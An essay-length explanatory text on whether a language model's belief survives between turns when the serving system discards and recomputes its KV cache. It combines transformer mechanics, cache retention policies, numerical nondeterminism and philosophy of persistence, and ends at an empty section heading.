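# Whether a transformer's belief persists between uses when its state is recomputed from the text

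## How a transformer keeps and rebuilds its state

Almost all current large language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network that processes sequences. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes a large set of intermediate numbers from the conversation so far, which make up its internal state. The computers that run the model keep part of this state in a store called the KV cache, but they discard it, often within minutes of the last message, and compute it again from the text when the user returns. If a model has taken in a fact during a conversation, does it still believe that fact while its state is gone, as people keep their beliefs while asleep? Or does it have a series of separate, short-lived states, each computed from the text?

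Suppose a user is organising a team meeting with a language model's help. At turn 2 (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), the user writes that the meeting has moved to Thursday. The next 37 turns cover catering, slides and a budget, with no mention of the day. At turn 40 the user asks for a plan for the week, and the model puts the rehearsal on Wednesday because the meeting is on Thursday. Between turns 2 and 40, did the model believe that the meeting was on Thursday?

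Philosophers distinguish two ways of having a belief. An occurrent belief is active in thought, while a standing belief (often called "dispositional") is one that a person holds even when not thinking about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous, though he seldom thinks about them. On a common view, Harry's memory stores a representation, and the belief becomes occurrent whenever he retrieves it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, note that the distinction presupposes that beliefs can be stored. A standing belief also differs from a readiness to form a belief that one does not yet hold. At turn 40 the model's processing plausibly contains something like an occurrent belief about Thursday. It is harder to say whether the model holds that belief during turns 3 to 39, and hardest for any hour when no computer is running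 the conversation.

Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. In *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which entity in a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) observe that even someone who regards such talk as a useful fiction still has to say which processes belong together. Someone who takes that view also still has to say whether a belief persists between uses. Readers who prefer "belief-like state" can substitute it for "belief" throughout.

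### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to a prediction of the next token. First, a table called the embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that Beckmann and Butlin use for their figures, has 80 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Both layers add their results to the vector. This running vector is the residual stream, and the vectors the network computes along the way are its activations. The network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine these operations, stay fixed after training.

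After the last block, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The serving program draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the token record, the full sequence of tokens in the conversation so far. The record does not include the probabilities. The chosen token becomes the input to the next pass.

Attention matters most for the Thursday example because only attention lets turn 40 use information from turn 2. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each token position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream. The key indexes the information at that position, the value carries that information, and the query describes what information to look for elsewhere in the text. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones and brings in the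 values from those positions, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the words "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There the perceptron layers combine the two names and retrieve from the weights the fact that this person plays basketball. A second head carries that result to "plays", where the network predicts "basketball". The last position therefore receives information that was partly computed at an earlier one. Similarly, the vectors at the word "Thursday" can encode that this is the new date of the user's meeting, which the word alone would not convey.

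### Why a new token leaves the old keys and values alone

For a head whose keys and queries have *d* numbers each, the output at position *t* is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, and the weights *a* at each position add up to 1. The condition *i* ≤ *t* expresses causal masking, which means a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

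This example uses a head with *d* = 2 and three tokens, "meeting", "moved" and "Thursday", followed by a fourth, "plan". The queries, keys and values below are invented.

| Position | Token | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meeting | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 2 | moved | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 3 | Thursday | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1.00, 1.34) |
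| 4 | plan | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1.30, 1.00) |

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its output equals its own value. At position 2, the query matches both available keys equally, so the output is the average of the first two values. At position 3, the dot products of the query with the three keys are 0, 2 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 0, 1.41 and 1.41, whose exponentials are 1, 4.11 and 4.11. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the weights 0.108, 0.446 and 0.446. The output is the weighted sum of the values, (1.00, 1.34).

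The fourth token's query gives the products 2, 0, 2 and 0, which lead to the weights 0.402, 0.098, 0.402 and 0.098 and an output of (1.30, 1.00). This calculation uses the first three keys and values without changing them. Without the mask, the query at "Thursday" would also match the key at "plan", and the output at position 3 would shift from (1.00, 1.34) to (1.00, 1.12).

The same holds for a deep network. The keys and values of the second block depend on the outputs of the first, which depend only on tokens up to the same position, and the same reasoning applies to every later block. Once the network has processed the word "Thursday" at turn 2, nothing written afterwards changes the keys and values at that position. A change earlier in the text can alter the keys and values at every position that follows it.

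### What the cache saves and how large it is

Serving programs store each key and value in the KV cache the first time the network computes it. For the next token, the network computes a query, key and value only at the new position and takes all the earlier keys and values from the cache. Popular accounts often describe a language model as processing the whole conversation afresh for each token, which would give the same result by the mathematics above but repeat a great deal of computation.

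Caching saves a lot of computation. Suppose the conversation has reached 8,000 tokens by turn 40 and the reply runs to 200. With a cache, the network processes about 200 positions to write the reply. Without one, it would process about 8,000 positions for the first token, one more than that for the second, and so on, for a total of about 1.6 million. The earlier text still affects every pass, because each new query is compared with all the stored keys, but the network reuses the results of earlier computation instead of processing the text again.

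When the cache is missing, the network runs through the recorded tokens from the start and recomputes the keys and values, which engineers call prefilling. Because all the tokens are already known, the network can process them in parallel, which makes prefilling much faster than generating the same text. Prefilling also doesn't sample any tokens. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, the model's own earlier replies now come from the transcript, so rebuilding the state cannot change what the model has already written. With the same weights and the same text, the rebuilt keys and values match the old ones apart from small numerical differences.

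Why would anyone throw the cache away? The reason is its size. For every token, Llama 3 70B stores a key and a value in each of 8 heads in each of 80 layers, and each of these vectors has 128 numbers. At two bytes a number this comes to

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 328 KB a token. The 8,000-token conversation about the meeting therefore needs a cache of 2.6 GB, and thirty conversations of that length would fill the memory of an 80 GB graphics processor. The token record of the same conversation, at four bytes a token, takes up 32 KB. The cache is some 80,000 times as large as the text from which the network can rebuild it. Llama 3 70B is also a small model by current standards, at least 20 times smaller than frontier systems according to Beckmann and Butlin.

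They calculate from the same figures that the model draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions) when it predicts the token after the 101st, and that each link carries a signal of 128 numbers. These counts measure capacity, not how much of it the model uses, but they show that a cached conversation contains far more than a copy of the words.

### How long providers keep the cache

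During a reply, the model uses the cache constantly. Between messages, the cache sits idle in a server's memory, and providers have to decide how long to keep it. They sell this storage to developers as "prompt caching", which speeds up the start of a reply and lowers the price. At OpenAI's standard rates, processing the same opening text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without the cache.

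Providers keep cached state only briefly. *Prompt caching*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts at each use, and offers one hour at a higher price. Anthropic warns that the time runs from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes, the user has about one minute left to answer before the entry expires. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models on its own cloud, typically clears an ordinary cache after 5 to 10 minutes without activity and always within an hour. OpenAI set the same limits when it introduced prompt caching.

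Providers have since begun to offer longer retention. For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI guarantees a minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes, or 12 hours for developers who pay more, and it keeps no cached keys and values beyond 24 hours. The guarantee applies to the price. A request within the period qualifies for the lower rate, but OpenAI does not promise that its servers will reuse the stored state every time, so a developer cannot be sure from the bill whether the model used stored keys and values or rebuilt them. DeepInfra, a company that hosts models for others, likewise describes ordinary cache reuse as "best-effort" and sells guaranteed windows of five minutes or one hour.

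A cache can also still exist but be unreachable. OpenAI stores cache entries on individual machines, and under heavy traffic a request may go to a machine that does not have the entry it needs. Beckmann and Butlin describe rebuilding the cache as the standard practice when a conversation moves between servers, because sending it across the network takes too many resources. They use the term "virtual instance" for a model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware carries out each step, so a single virtual instance may run on several machines.

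Very short conversations may get no cache between requests. OpenAI's newer models require a shared opening of at least 1,024 tokens for caching. If each turn in the meeting example takes 200 tokens, the conversation passes that length around turn 6. Until then, the network recomputes the state at the word "Thursday" with every new message.

If the user finishes turn 39 at noon and sends the next message at two o'clock, the cache will have expired under either of Anthropic's lifetimes, and the network will rebuild the keys and values for all 39 turns before it starts on the plan. With OpenAI's 12-hour option, the keys and values may still be stored. Whether they are kept over the break depends on the storage price the developer chose. The user would notice at most a slower start to the reply, and the plan should put the rehearsal on Wednesday in both cases.

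### When the text itself changes

Providers reuse a cache only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. This follows from causal masking, since changing one word can affect the keys and values at all later positions. If a developer puts the current time at the top of each request, the provider has to recompute the rest of the conversation every time. Switching models also forces recomputation, because keys and values computed with one set of weights don't work with another. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant, Anthropic tells users that switching models partway through a conversation means processing the entire history again.

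In long conversations, the application can make a more drastic change by replacing the earlier messages with a summary, which both companies call compaction. The cache for the old messages then no longer matches the text, and it can't be rebuilt because the original messages are no longer in the input. The model still has Thursday as the date if the summary mentions it. Claude Code can also compact a long conversation while the user is away. It removes the oldest images from its requests when their number or total size reaches a limit, so if the user had announced the new date in a screenshot of a calendar, the model could lose it.

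Many current models write out reasoning before the visible reply. These reasoning tokens have keys and values like any others, but some chat formats delete those of earlier turns from the record before the next request, while others keep them. OpenAI's caching guide includes a sample request with the reasoning context set to "all_turns", which, judging by its name, keeps the reasoning from every turn.

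Deleting text can also remove information about it that the model stored at later tokens. Suppose the model at turn 2 reasons that Thursday clashes with a delivery the user mentioned at turn 1, and then replies only "Noted". While the reasoning remains in place, the keys and values at "Noted" can carry information about the clash, because the network computed them with the reasoning in its context. Once the application deletes the reasoning, the network has to recompute the keys and values at "Noted" without it. The model may work out the clash again, since both facts are still in the record, but it isn't guaranteed to.

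### The claim that language models are stateless

Writers on AI often call language models stateless. In *Position*, a paper on agents built from language models, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that a language model keeps no lasting record of prompts and outputs between interactions, and that each exchange stands alone unless someone supplies the earlier text again. They conclude that a model in use has no state transitions in the classical sense. In their view, adding the conversation history to the prompt does not change this, because it only carries old text forward and the underlying model remains stateless. Any apparent persistence then depends on how somebody selects, shortens or appends that text.

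*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "LLMs are stateless and remember nothing" as one. Lin takes "stateless" to mean only that the weights do not change while the model is in use. The model can still use whatever the product includes in the current prompt, and many products also store notes or user profiles separately.

Perrier and Bennett's denial of state transitions is correct about the weights. It also fairly describes how a program addresses the model. Anthropic explains that Claude Code sends the full context with each message because the model retains nothing between requests. But the denial does not fit what happens during a conversation, when the model has a state in the ordinary engineering sense. The KV cache grows with each token, and its contents affect the next one.

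They can reasonably reply that the cache is just a way of saving time, since the weights and the token record already determine everything in it. OpenAI tells developers that caching does not change how the model generates its output. The text also takes precedence over the cache. If the user deletes turn 2, the stored keys and values from that point on no longer match the conversation, so the servers stop using them and the information about Thursday is lost. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a state that can always be derived again from the text counts as the model's own, a question the mechanics do not settle.

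Four things could hold the belief about Thursday between turn 2 and turn 40: the weights, the token record, the cache and the other activations. Lin divides memory into weights, context and external memory, which covers the first two. The cache and the other activations need separate entries because they last for very different lengths of time. The table leaves out external stores such as user profiles, which mostly connect one conversation with another.

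| Possible holder | What it contains about Thursday | How long it lasts | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | The date as the network processes it at this moment | One forward pass, apart from the keys and values that go into the cache | Every new token |
| KV cache | Keys and values at the word "Thursday" and at later positions that drew on it | The length of a reply, then usually between five minutes and 24 hours | New tokens add entries; expiry, another machine, another model or an edit to earlier text puts it out of use |
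| Token record | The user's sentence from turn 2 | As long as the user or the application keeps the conversation | New messages, edits, compaction, removal of reasoning or images |
| Weights | Nothing about this meeting; general knowledge of weekdays, meetings and what it means to move one | As long as the developer keeps the model in service | Further training |

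## Whether a rebuilt state is the same state

When the user returns after a two-hour break and the cache has expired, the network recomputes the keys and values at "Thursday" from the token record. Whether the model then has its old state back or a new state just like it depends on what "persist" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

When people say a state persists, they sometimes mean continuation, where one particular state goes on existing, as a dent in a car door does from Monday to Tuesday. Sometimes they mean recurrence, where a state of the same type occurs again, as when someone complains of the same headache every spring. And sometimes they mean only that the state has a lasting basis, where whatever produces it stays in place. A bakery's rye loaf can last a century in this sense because the recipe survives, although customers eat each loaf within days.

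### A screen, a memory chip and a sonata

Many computer screens redraw their picture 60 times a second, each time from a frame stored in video memory. The picture already on the screen plays no part in producing the next one, so if a fault turned a few pixels green during one redraw, the next would correct them. Strictly speaking, the picture recurs from a lasting stored frame rather than continuing, although most people would say that the same picture had been on the screen all morning.

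A computer's main memory also needs constant renewal, because it stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away. The memory circuits read every cell and write its bit back, typically about 16 times a second. Unlike with the screen, the circuits take the bit from the cell itself. If a stray particle flips a 0 to a 1, every later refresh preserves the mistake. Engineers say the memory has held the bit the whole time, and this seems right, because the charge at each moment depends on the charge before it.

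A pianist who plays a sonata on Friday and again on Saturday works from the same score both times. If she plays a wrong note on Friday, she won't repeat it on Saturday unless she has learned it by mistake. The two performances are only loosely of the same type, since the tempo and touch will differ a little.

Graphics processors keep the KV cache in memory that loses its contents unless the hardware keeps rewriting them. The hardware rewrites a cache tens of thousands of times while it sits idle for an hour. So we can't conclude that a state has failed to continue just because it was rewritten, and we also need to consider what the state was rewritten from.

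The four possible holders of the belief about Thursday come out differently:

| Possible holder | Does one particular state continue? | Does a state of the same type occur again? | Does the basis last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at "Thursday" | No, they last for one forward pass | Yes, whenever the network processes the text again | Yes, in the token record and the weights |
| KV cache | Yes, until it expires or the server discards it | Yes, after recomputation | Yes, in the token record and the weights |
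| Token record | Yes, while someone keeps the conversation | Yes, as a copy in each new request | It is one half of the basis |
| Weights | Yes, while the model stays in service | Yes, as copies on many machines | They are the other half |

The token record and the weights persist most clearly between uses, but they are a stored sentence and a set of parameters. Whether a stored sentence could amount to a belief is a separate question. The cache is the hard case because whether it lasts over a lunch break depends on how long the provider stores it.

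Whether a state recurs also depends on how finely one sorts states into types. At turn 40 the network is processing a new position in the text, so its activations there differ numerically from those at "Thursday". If both sets of activations carry the information that the meeting is on Thursday, they are the same type of state when sorted by content, but different types when sorted by exact values.

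### What causes the later state

Write *x* for the token record at noon, *W* for the weights, and *f* for the whole computation that turns text into keys and values. The cache at noon is

$$C_{\text{noon}} = f_W(x)$$

If the server keeps the cache, the state at two o'clock is simply what it stored at noon. If the server discards the cache, the network computes the state from the text:

$$\text{kept:}\quad C_{\text{two}} = C_{\text{noon}}\qquad\qquad \text{recomputed:}\quad C_{\text{two}} = f_W(x)$$

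When the state is kept, the text produces the noon state, which produces the state at two, which produces the reply. When the state is recomputed, the text produces both states separately, and the noon state has no direct part in producing the later one. The two states are then like two prints from one photographic negative, which match because both came from the negative, not because one was made from the other.

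An earlier state can still influence a later one indirectly, through the words it led the model to write. The model's state at turn 2 helped determine its reply, and that reply is now part of the text from which the network rebuilds everything after it. But a reply as short as "Noted" can carry forward very little of the far larger cached state that produced it. Because of causal masking, the reply also can't affect the state rebuilt at the word "Thursday", which comes earlier in the text.

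In exact arithmetic, both expressions for the state at two o'clock give the same numbers, and therefore the same probabilities for every possible reply. Nothing in the conversation could reveal which of the two histories had taken place, except perhaps a slower start to the reply. Even an engineer who read out the machine's entire memory at two o'clock could not tell which had happened.

An intervention can distinguish a kept state from a rebuilt one. In the example with invented numbers, the value vector at "Thursday" was (2, 2), and the head's output at the word "plan" was (1.30, 1.00). Suppose that during the break an engineer changes the stored value to (2, 0) but not the text. If the server keeps the cache, the output at "plan" becomes (1.30, 0.20), and the model's reply may change with it. If the server discards the cache, the network computes (2, 2) again from the text, and the output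 returns to (1.30, 1.00). Conversely, an engineer who changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in the text and forces the server to keep using the old cache will get a reply based on Thursday. Commercial servers prevent this by checking that the text matches, but anyone running an open-weight model can do it.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon used a similar test in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984) to separate causal processes from things that merely look like them. A rotating lamp moves a spot of light around the walls of a room. Someone who holds a red filter against the wall turns the spot red there, but it is white again as soon as it moves on, because the lamp produces it anew at each place. A scratch on a moving car stays with the car. By Salmon's test, a kept cache is like the car, while the series of states a network rebuilds from the text is like the spot of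 light.

Once the state exists, however, the network's next step depends only on the numbers in it, regardless of how they were produced. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, showed this by running two questions through a small model, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language of France. At a chosen layer, they replaced the residual vectors of the French question with those of the Australian one. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as when it is given the Australian question directly. They got this result at all 30 layers of one model and all 24 of another. The architecture practically guarantees it, since a network that receives every vector of another run will complete that run.

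### Whether the earlier state has to cause the later one

Philosophers often hold that a thing lasts through time only if its earlier condition helps cause its later one. A table is here now with a stain on it partly because it was here a minute ago with the same stain. They call this immanent causation and contrast it with the action of one thing on another.

Sydney Shoemaker argued for such a requirement in "Identity, Properties, and Causality" (1979). He imagined a machine that destroyed a table and another that happened to create an exactly similar one in the same place at the same moment. A bystander would see nothing unusual, but it seems wrong to say that the original table is still there, because the new table got its shape and stain from the machine and not from the old table. Recomputation closely fits this description, since the server discards the cache and the network makes a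 matching one, with the old cache contributing nothing to the match. If Shoemaker's requirement applies to states as it does to tables, the state at two o'clock is a new one.

A state may be able to persist even if its earlier stages do not cause its later ones. A floodlit wall stays bright all night, although the lamp, not the wall's earlier brightness, causes the brightness at each moment. If someone altered the light at one spot on the wall, the change would not last. Still, people correctly say that the wall has been bright since dusk. For a condition like this, it seems enough that the same thing goes on having the same property, whatever the cause. Someone who thinks of belief as a condition of the model, rather than an object inside it, can therefore accept that recomputation preserves it. The time between uses remains a difficulty, because the floodlight shines all night, while the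 network computes nothing until the user returns.

Under the causal requirement, whether the belief about Thursday persisted over the break would depend on whether the developer had paid for longer storage, although the model would write the same plan either way. This is awkward but not absurd, since people care whether a painting is the original even when a perfect copy looks the same. But whether a belief continued would then be a poor guide to what the model will do. A critic might also doubt the connection between one token and the next while the cache is in use, because the chosen word reveals only part of what produced it.

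Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) considers more permissive views of causation. It distinguishes three views of how a person's later mental states must come from the earlier ones for their mental life to continue: by the normal cause, by any reliable cause, or by any cause at all. In Parfit's best-known case, a machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it, and builds a replica on Mars from the scan. On the more permissive views, this preserves what matters. Recomputation is very reliable, but it fails even the most permissive view, which still requires the earlier state to be among the causes of the later one. The scan is an effect of the traveller's earlier state and carries that state forward, whereas the token record existed before the state at "Thursday" and helped to cause it.

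Software can do something much closer to Parfit's case by saving the cache to disk and loading it later. *Byte-Exact KV-State Grafting Turns a Frozen Small Model into a Verified-Knowledge Flywheel* (2026) reports tests of such a system on models including Google's Gemma 4 12B. A program saved the keys and values for a piece of text, loaded them into a fresh session, and compared the model's raw output scores with those from an ordinary run. The scores matched byte for byte in all five trials on a small test model, and the check also passed on Gemma. The tests used special settings under which two ordinary runs also match exactly. The developers ran the tests themselves on a proprietary system, so outsiders cannot repeat the saving and loading without access to it.

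A saved cache passes the intervention test, because changing the file would change what the model does after loading it. Loading the cache is roughly like playing a recording of Friday's performance, including any wrong notes, while recomputing the state is like playing from the score again on Saturday.

The exact match held only when the program put the saved state back at its original position in the text. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the same words give different keys at different places. Moving a saved block by 8 to 4,096 positions changed the output probabilities slightly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.015. This measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another is zero when they are identical. Two ordinary runs at different positions differed by almost the same amount, 0.014, so loading the saved state added very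 little to the difference. The developers do not claim that a state saved on one type of chip will give identical bytes on another.

### How exactly the network rebuilds its state

A state of the same type occurs again only if recomputation gives the right numbers. Engineers usually assume it does. The best-known evidence comes from Qasim and colleagues, who tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In every model that uses ordinary attention throughout, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit. This held in three number formats and, on the two models they checked for this, for texts of 16 to 256 tokens.

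They did not start from the text, however. During a forward pass they saved the residual vector that entered each layer, and then repeated only the last step, in which the network turns that vector into a key and a value:

$$k = R_p\,\bar h\,W_k \qquad v = \bar h\,W_v$$

Here *h̄* is the residual vector after rescaling, the *W*s are fixed weight matrices, and *R* is the rotation for position *p*. Repeating the same multiplication on the same numbers gives the same answer, so the zeros are expected. After a break, the network must also recompute the residual vectors layer by layer, and small differences can arise at each step.

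A second experiment by the same group comes closer to the case of the returning user. They had each model write 30 tokens with a cache, then 30 without one, feeding in the entire text again for each new token. The model always chose the most probable token. For each of the six models, the two texts were identical. The runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This supports the usual assumption, but 30 tokens is only two or three sentences, and the states could differ even though the words match.

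One of the six models, Gemma 3 4B, was an exception to the bit-for-bit result. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a limited window of recent text, and the recomputed keys in those layers did not match the originals, although the values did. When the researchers used their simple recomputation method on a test of common-sense reasoning, the model's score fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing. They attributed this to the method ignoring the window. A server has to rebuild a state by the same rules as the original computation, and for some models that takes more than running the text through each layer.

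### Why the same text can give different replies

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, usually because the software draws each token at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program always take the most probable token. The same text should then produce the same reply every time.

A state recomputed from the same text often differs from the original. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model was about to give Feynman's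 place of birth, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Rounding can make a rebuilt state differ from the original. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Adding from the left, it gets 1234 at each step and rounds it to 1230 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240. A forward pass contains an enormous number of such sums.

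The variation arises mainly because servers handle several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests can change the order in which numbers are added. Each processor can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split a long sum between several processors to keep them all busy and then add up the partial results. The numbers in one user's conversation can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although no information passes between them. Many engineers blamed the thousands of small processors in a graphics chip, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this wasn't the main cause, because repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

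Keeping or discarding the cache can have the same effect. Suppose the software adds up attention in blocks of 32 positions, with 80 positions in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it uses three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. If it recomputes all 128 together, it uses four blocks, so it groups the sums differently. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of these routines that always add in the same order, regardless of the batch size or how much of the text is cached. With those routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

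Such consistency makes models run more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, the lab's version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26, a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a version of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, that still reuses cached state between requests.

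Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) later found much larger effects from caching itself. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, they ran three models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with and without a cache, on the same machine. In all 31,500 pairs of replies they compared, the two texts differed within the first 128 tokens. When they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which are rounded far less, they found no changed tokens in 600 problems per model.

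The switch to 32 bits is good evidence that rounding was responsible, but the size of the effect is harder to accept. In the main comparison, the probabilities with and without a cache had an average divergence of between 10 and 13, which means the two runs' predictions had almost nothing in common. In the comparison of number formats, the same models at 16 bits had a divergence of about 0.11, and only about 1% of tokens changed. At that rate, if the changes were independent of each other, about a quarter of 128-token replies should have been identical. The larger figure may include steps after the two texts first differed, when the models were continuing different sentences. Chodavarapu and Xu also report that the cached runs got more answers right in eight of nine conditions, but this is weak evidence about which method is better, because no condition scored above 6.6%, partly because the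 replies were cut short. They concluded that the errors are in the cache because changing the residual vectors did not remove them, but they did not replace the cached numbers directly.

These results show that rebuilding the state on ordinary servers reproduces it closely but often not bit for bit. Repeated runs of the same prompt can also differ, and Thinking Machines Lab got different replies from such requests. If two states had to agree in every bit to be of the same type, two users who typed the same question a minute apart could easily put the model into states of different types, and few people would accept that. For the belief about Thursday, the difference matters only if it changes the content. In the Feynman example, the content did not change at the point where the replies first diverged, since Queens is part of New York City. A rounding error is likely to change a token only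 where two candidates are almost equally probable. It could change the plan from "Wednesday morning" to "Wednesday afternoon" if the model gave them nearly equal probabilities, but it is very unlikely to move the meeting to another day when the record plainly states the date.

### Whether different texts can give the same state

The network computes the state from the text, so the same text gives the same state, apart from rounding. Two different texts might well give the same state too, because the network repeatedly compresses and rescales its vectors. Mathematicians call a function injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

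Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard transformers the function from text to state is injective with probability one. Their proof concerns the state at the last token, which they write as *r*(*s*; *θ*) for a text *s* and weights *θ*. For two different texts they consider the squared distance between the two states:

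$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

A transformer's operations are very smooth (real-analytic) functions of its weights, and so is *h*, which measures the difference between the two states. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues show how to choose weights for which the two states differ, so *h* is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, which have zero chance of falling on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that ordinary training steps cannot squeeze a region that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't bring the weights there either.

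Exceptions are possible, but someone would have to construct them, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary exactly the same embedding. The proof also does not strictly cover real computers, which can represent only finitely many numbers. The researchers therefore looked directly for collisions, meaning different texts that produce the same state. They took 100,000 texts from the web, encyclopaedia articles and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs of states in each of several models, and found no collisions. They then took the ten texts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. They also found none when the weights were stored with only 4 or 8 bits.

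They also showed how to recover the text from the states. Because of causal masking, a program can try candidates for the first token until one gives the observed state, then do the same for each later token in turn. From the states at one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, their program recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds per text on average. The program needs the states at all positions. Recovering a text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave a practical method to future work.

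Anyone who has the states and the weights can work out the text, which affects the argument about whether the cache is the model's own state or just a copy of information in the text. People who call the cache redundant point out that the text determines it, but by the same standard the text is redundant too. The two differ in causal order, because the network computes the states from the text, and the reverse happens only if somebody runs a program like the one just described.

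The result also shows that sorting states by their exact numbers produces very narrow types. "The meeting has moved to Thursday" and "The meeting is now on Thursday" give different states, and so does the first sentence with an extra comma. If a belief were a state in this narrow sense, correcting a typing error at turn 1 would replace every belief the model formed afterwards. A belief must correspond to a much broader type, such as all the states that lead a model to treat Thursday as the day of the meeting. Injectivity can't show which states belong to such a type. It guarantees that the numbers contain some trace of every word, but not that the model uses it.

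The same work suggests a workable standard for rounding differences. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their program still finds the right text when each state has shifted by less than half the distance to the nearest alternative. A rebuilt state within that limit can still be matched to its text and no other, even if some of its bits have changed.

### Compressed caches, shortened texts and new models

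So far the cache has contained exactly what the network would compute from the full text. Providers and developers sometimes change this to save memory, commonly through eviction, which deletes the cached keys and values at positions that seem unimportant. Qasim and colleagues compared five eviction methods on two small models with 512 tokens of context. Even when the methods kept 75% of the cache, the models' replies matched those from a full cache in only 6% to 28% of tokens. Token matching is a harsh measure, since a reply that says the same thing in other words scores badly, and the test used just five prompts. But the states were clearly no longer the same in any strict sense.

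Eviction can also make a rebuilt state retain more than a kept one. Suppose the software deletes the entries around the word "Thursday" at turn 20 because nothing has drawn on them for a while. The state continues without a break, but the model may no longer be able to give the date. If the server then discards the whole cache and recomputes it from the record, the model can give the date again. An observer could therefore tell a kept state from a rebuilt one by asking a question, because the kept cache depends on the deletion rule as well as on the text and the weights. Someone who insists on continuation would have to say that the belief faded while the state persisted and returned when a new state replaced it.

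Shortening the text can have the opposite effect. Suppose an application drops the oldest messages, including turn 2. Recomputing from the shortened text would remove whatever depended on them, as it did with the deleted reasoning about the delivery. But if the software removes only the entries for the dropped messages and keeps the later ones unchanged, those later entries can still carry information from turn 2, because the network computed them while that turn was still in the text. The model might then keep treating Thursday as the date, although no sentence in the remaining text explains why. In that case the earlier state is a cause of the later one, and recomputing from the current text would not reproduce the later state.

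Replacing the model is the most extreme change. The new weights produce different numbers from the same text, so only the token record continues, and no state recurs in the narrow sense. The new model will still very probably schedule the rehearsal for Wednesday, since it receives the same sentence and has learned the same facts about weekdays. If states are classified by content, then, a state of the same type does recur. But two different models could process the same transcript at the same moment, and few people would conclude that they had a single belief between them. Anyone who relies on content therefore needs a further condition about whose belief it is.

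## What experiments show about states that were never written down

The user's sentence about Thursday stays in the token record, so the network can always recover the date. Information that never appeared in the text is a harder test. Suppose that at turn 2 the user asks the model to pick a day for a surprise lunch and keep it secret until turn 40, and the model replies "Done". If the model has picked a day, the choice can exist only in its internal state, because nothing in the conversation reveals it.

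Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds discussed a similar case in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions. The paper argues that a chatbot in the first role never settles on an object. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the other player gives up, it names something that fits them all. Anyone can check this by regenerating the chatbot's last reply from the same point in the conversation. The chatbot may name a different object each time, whereas a person who had chosen a teapot would always say "teapot".

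### The number-guessing test

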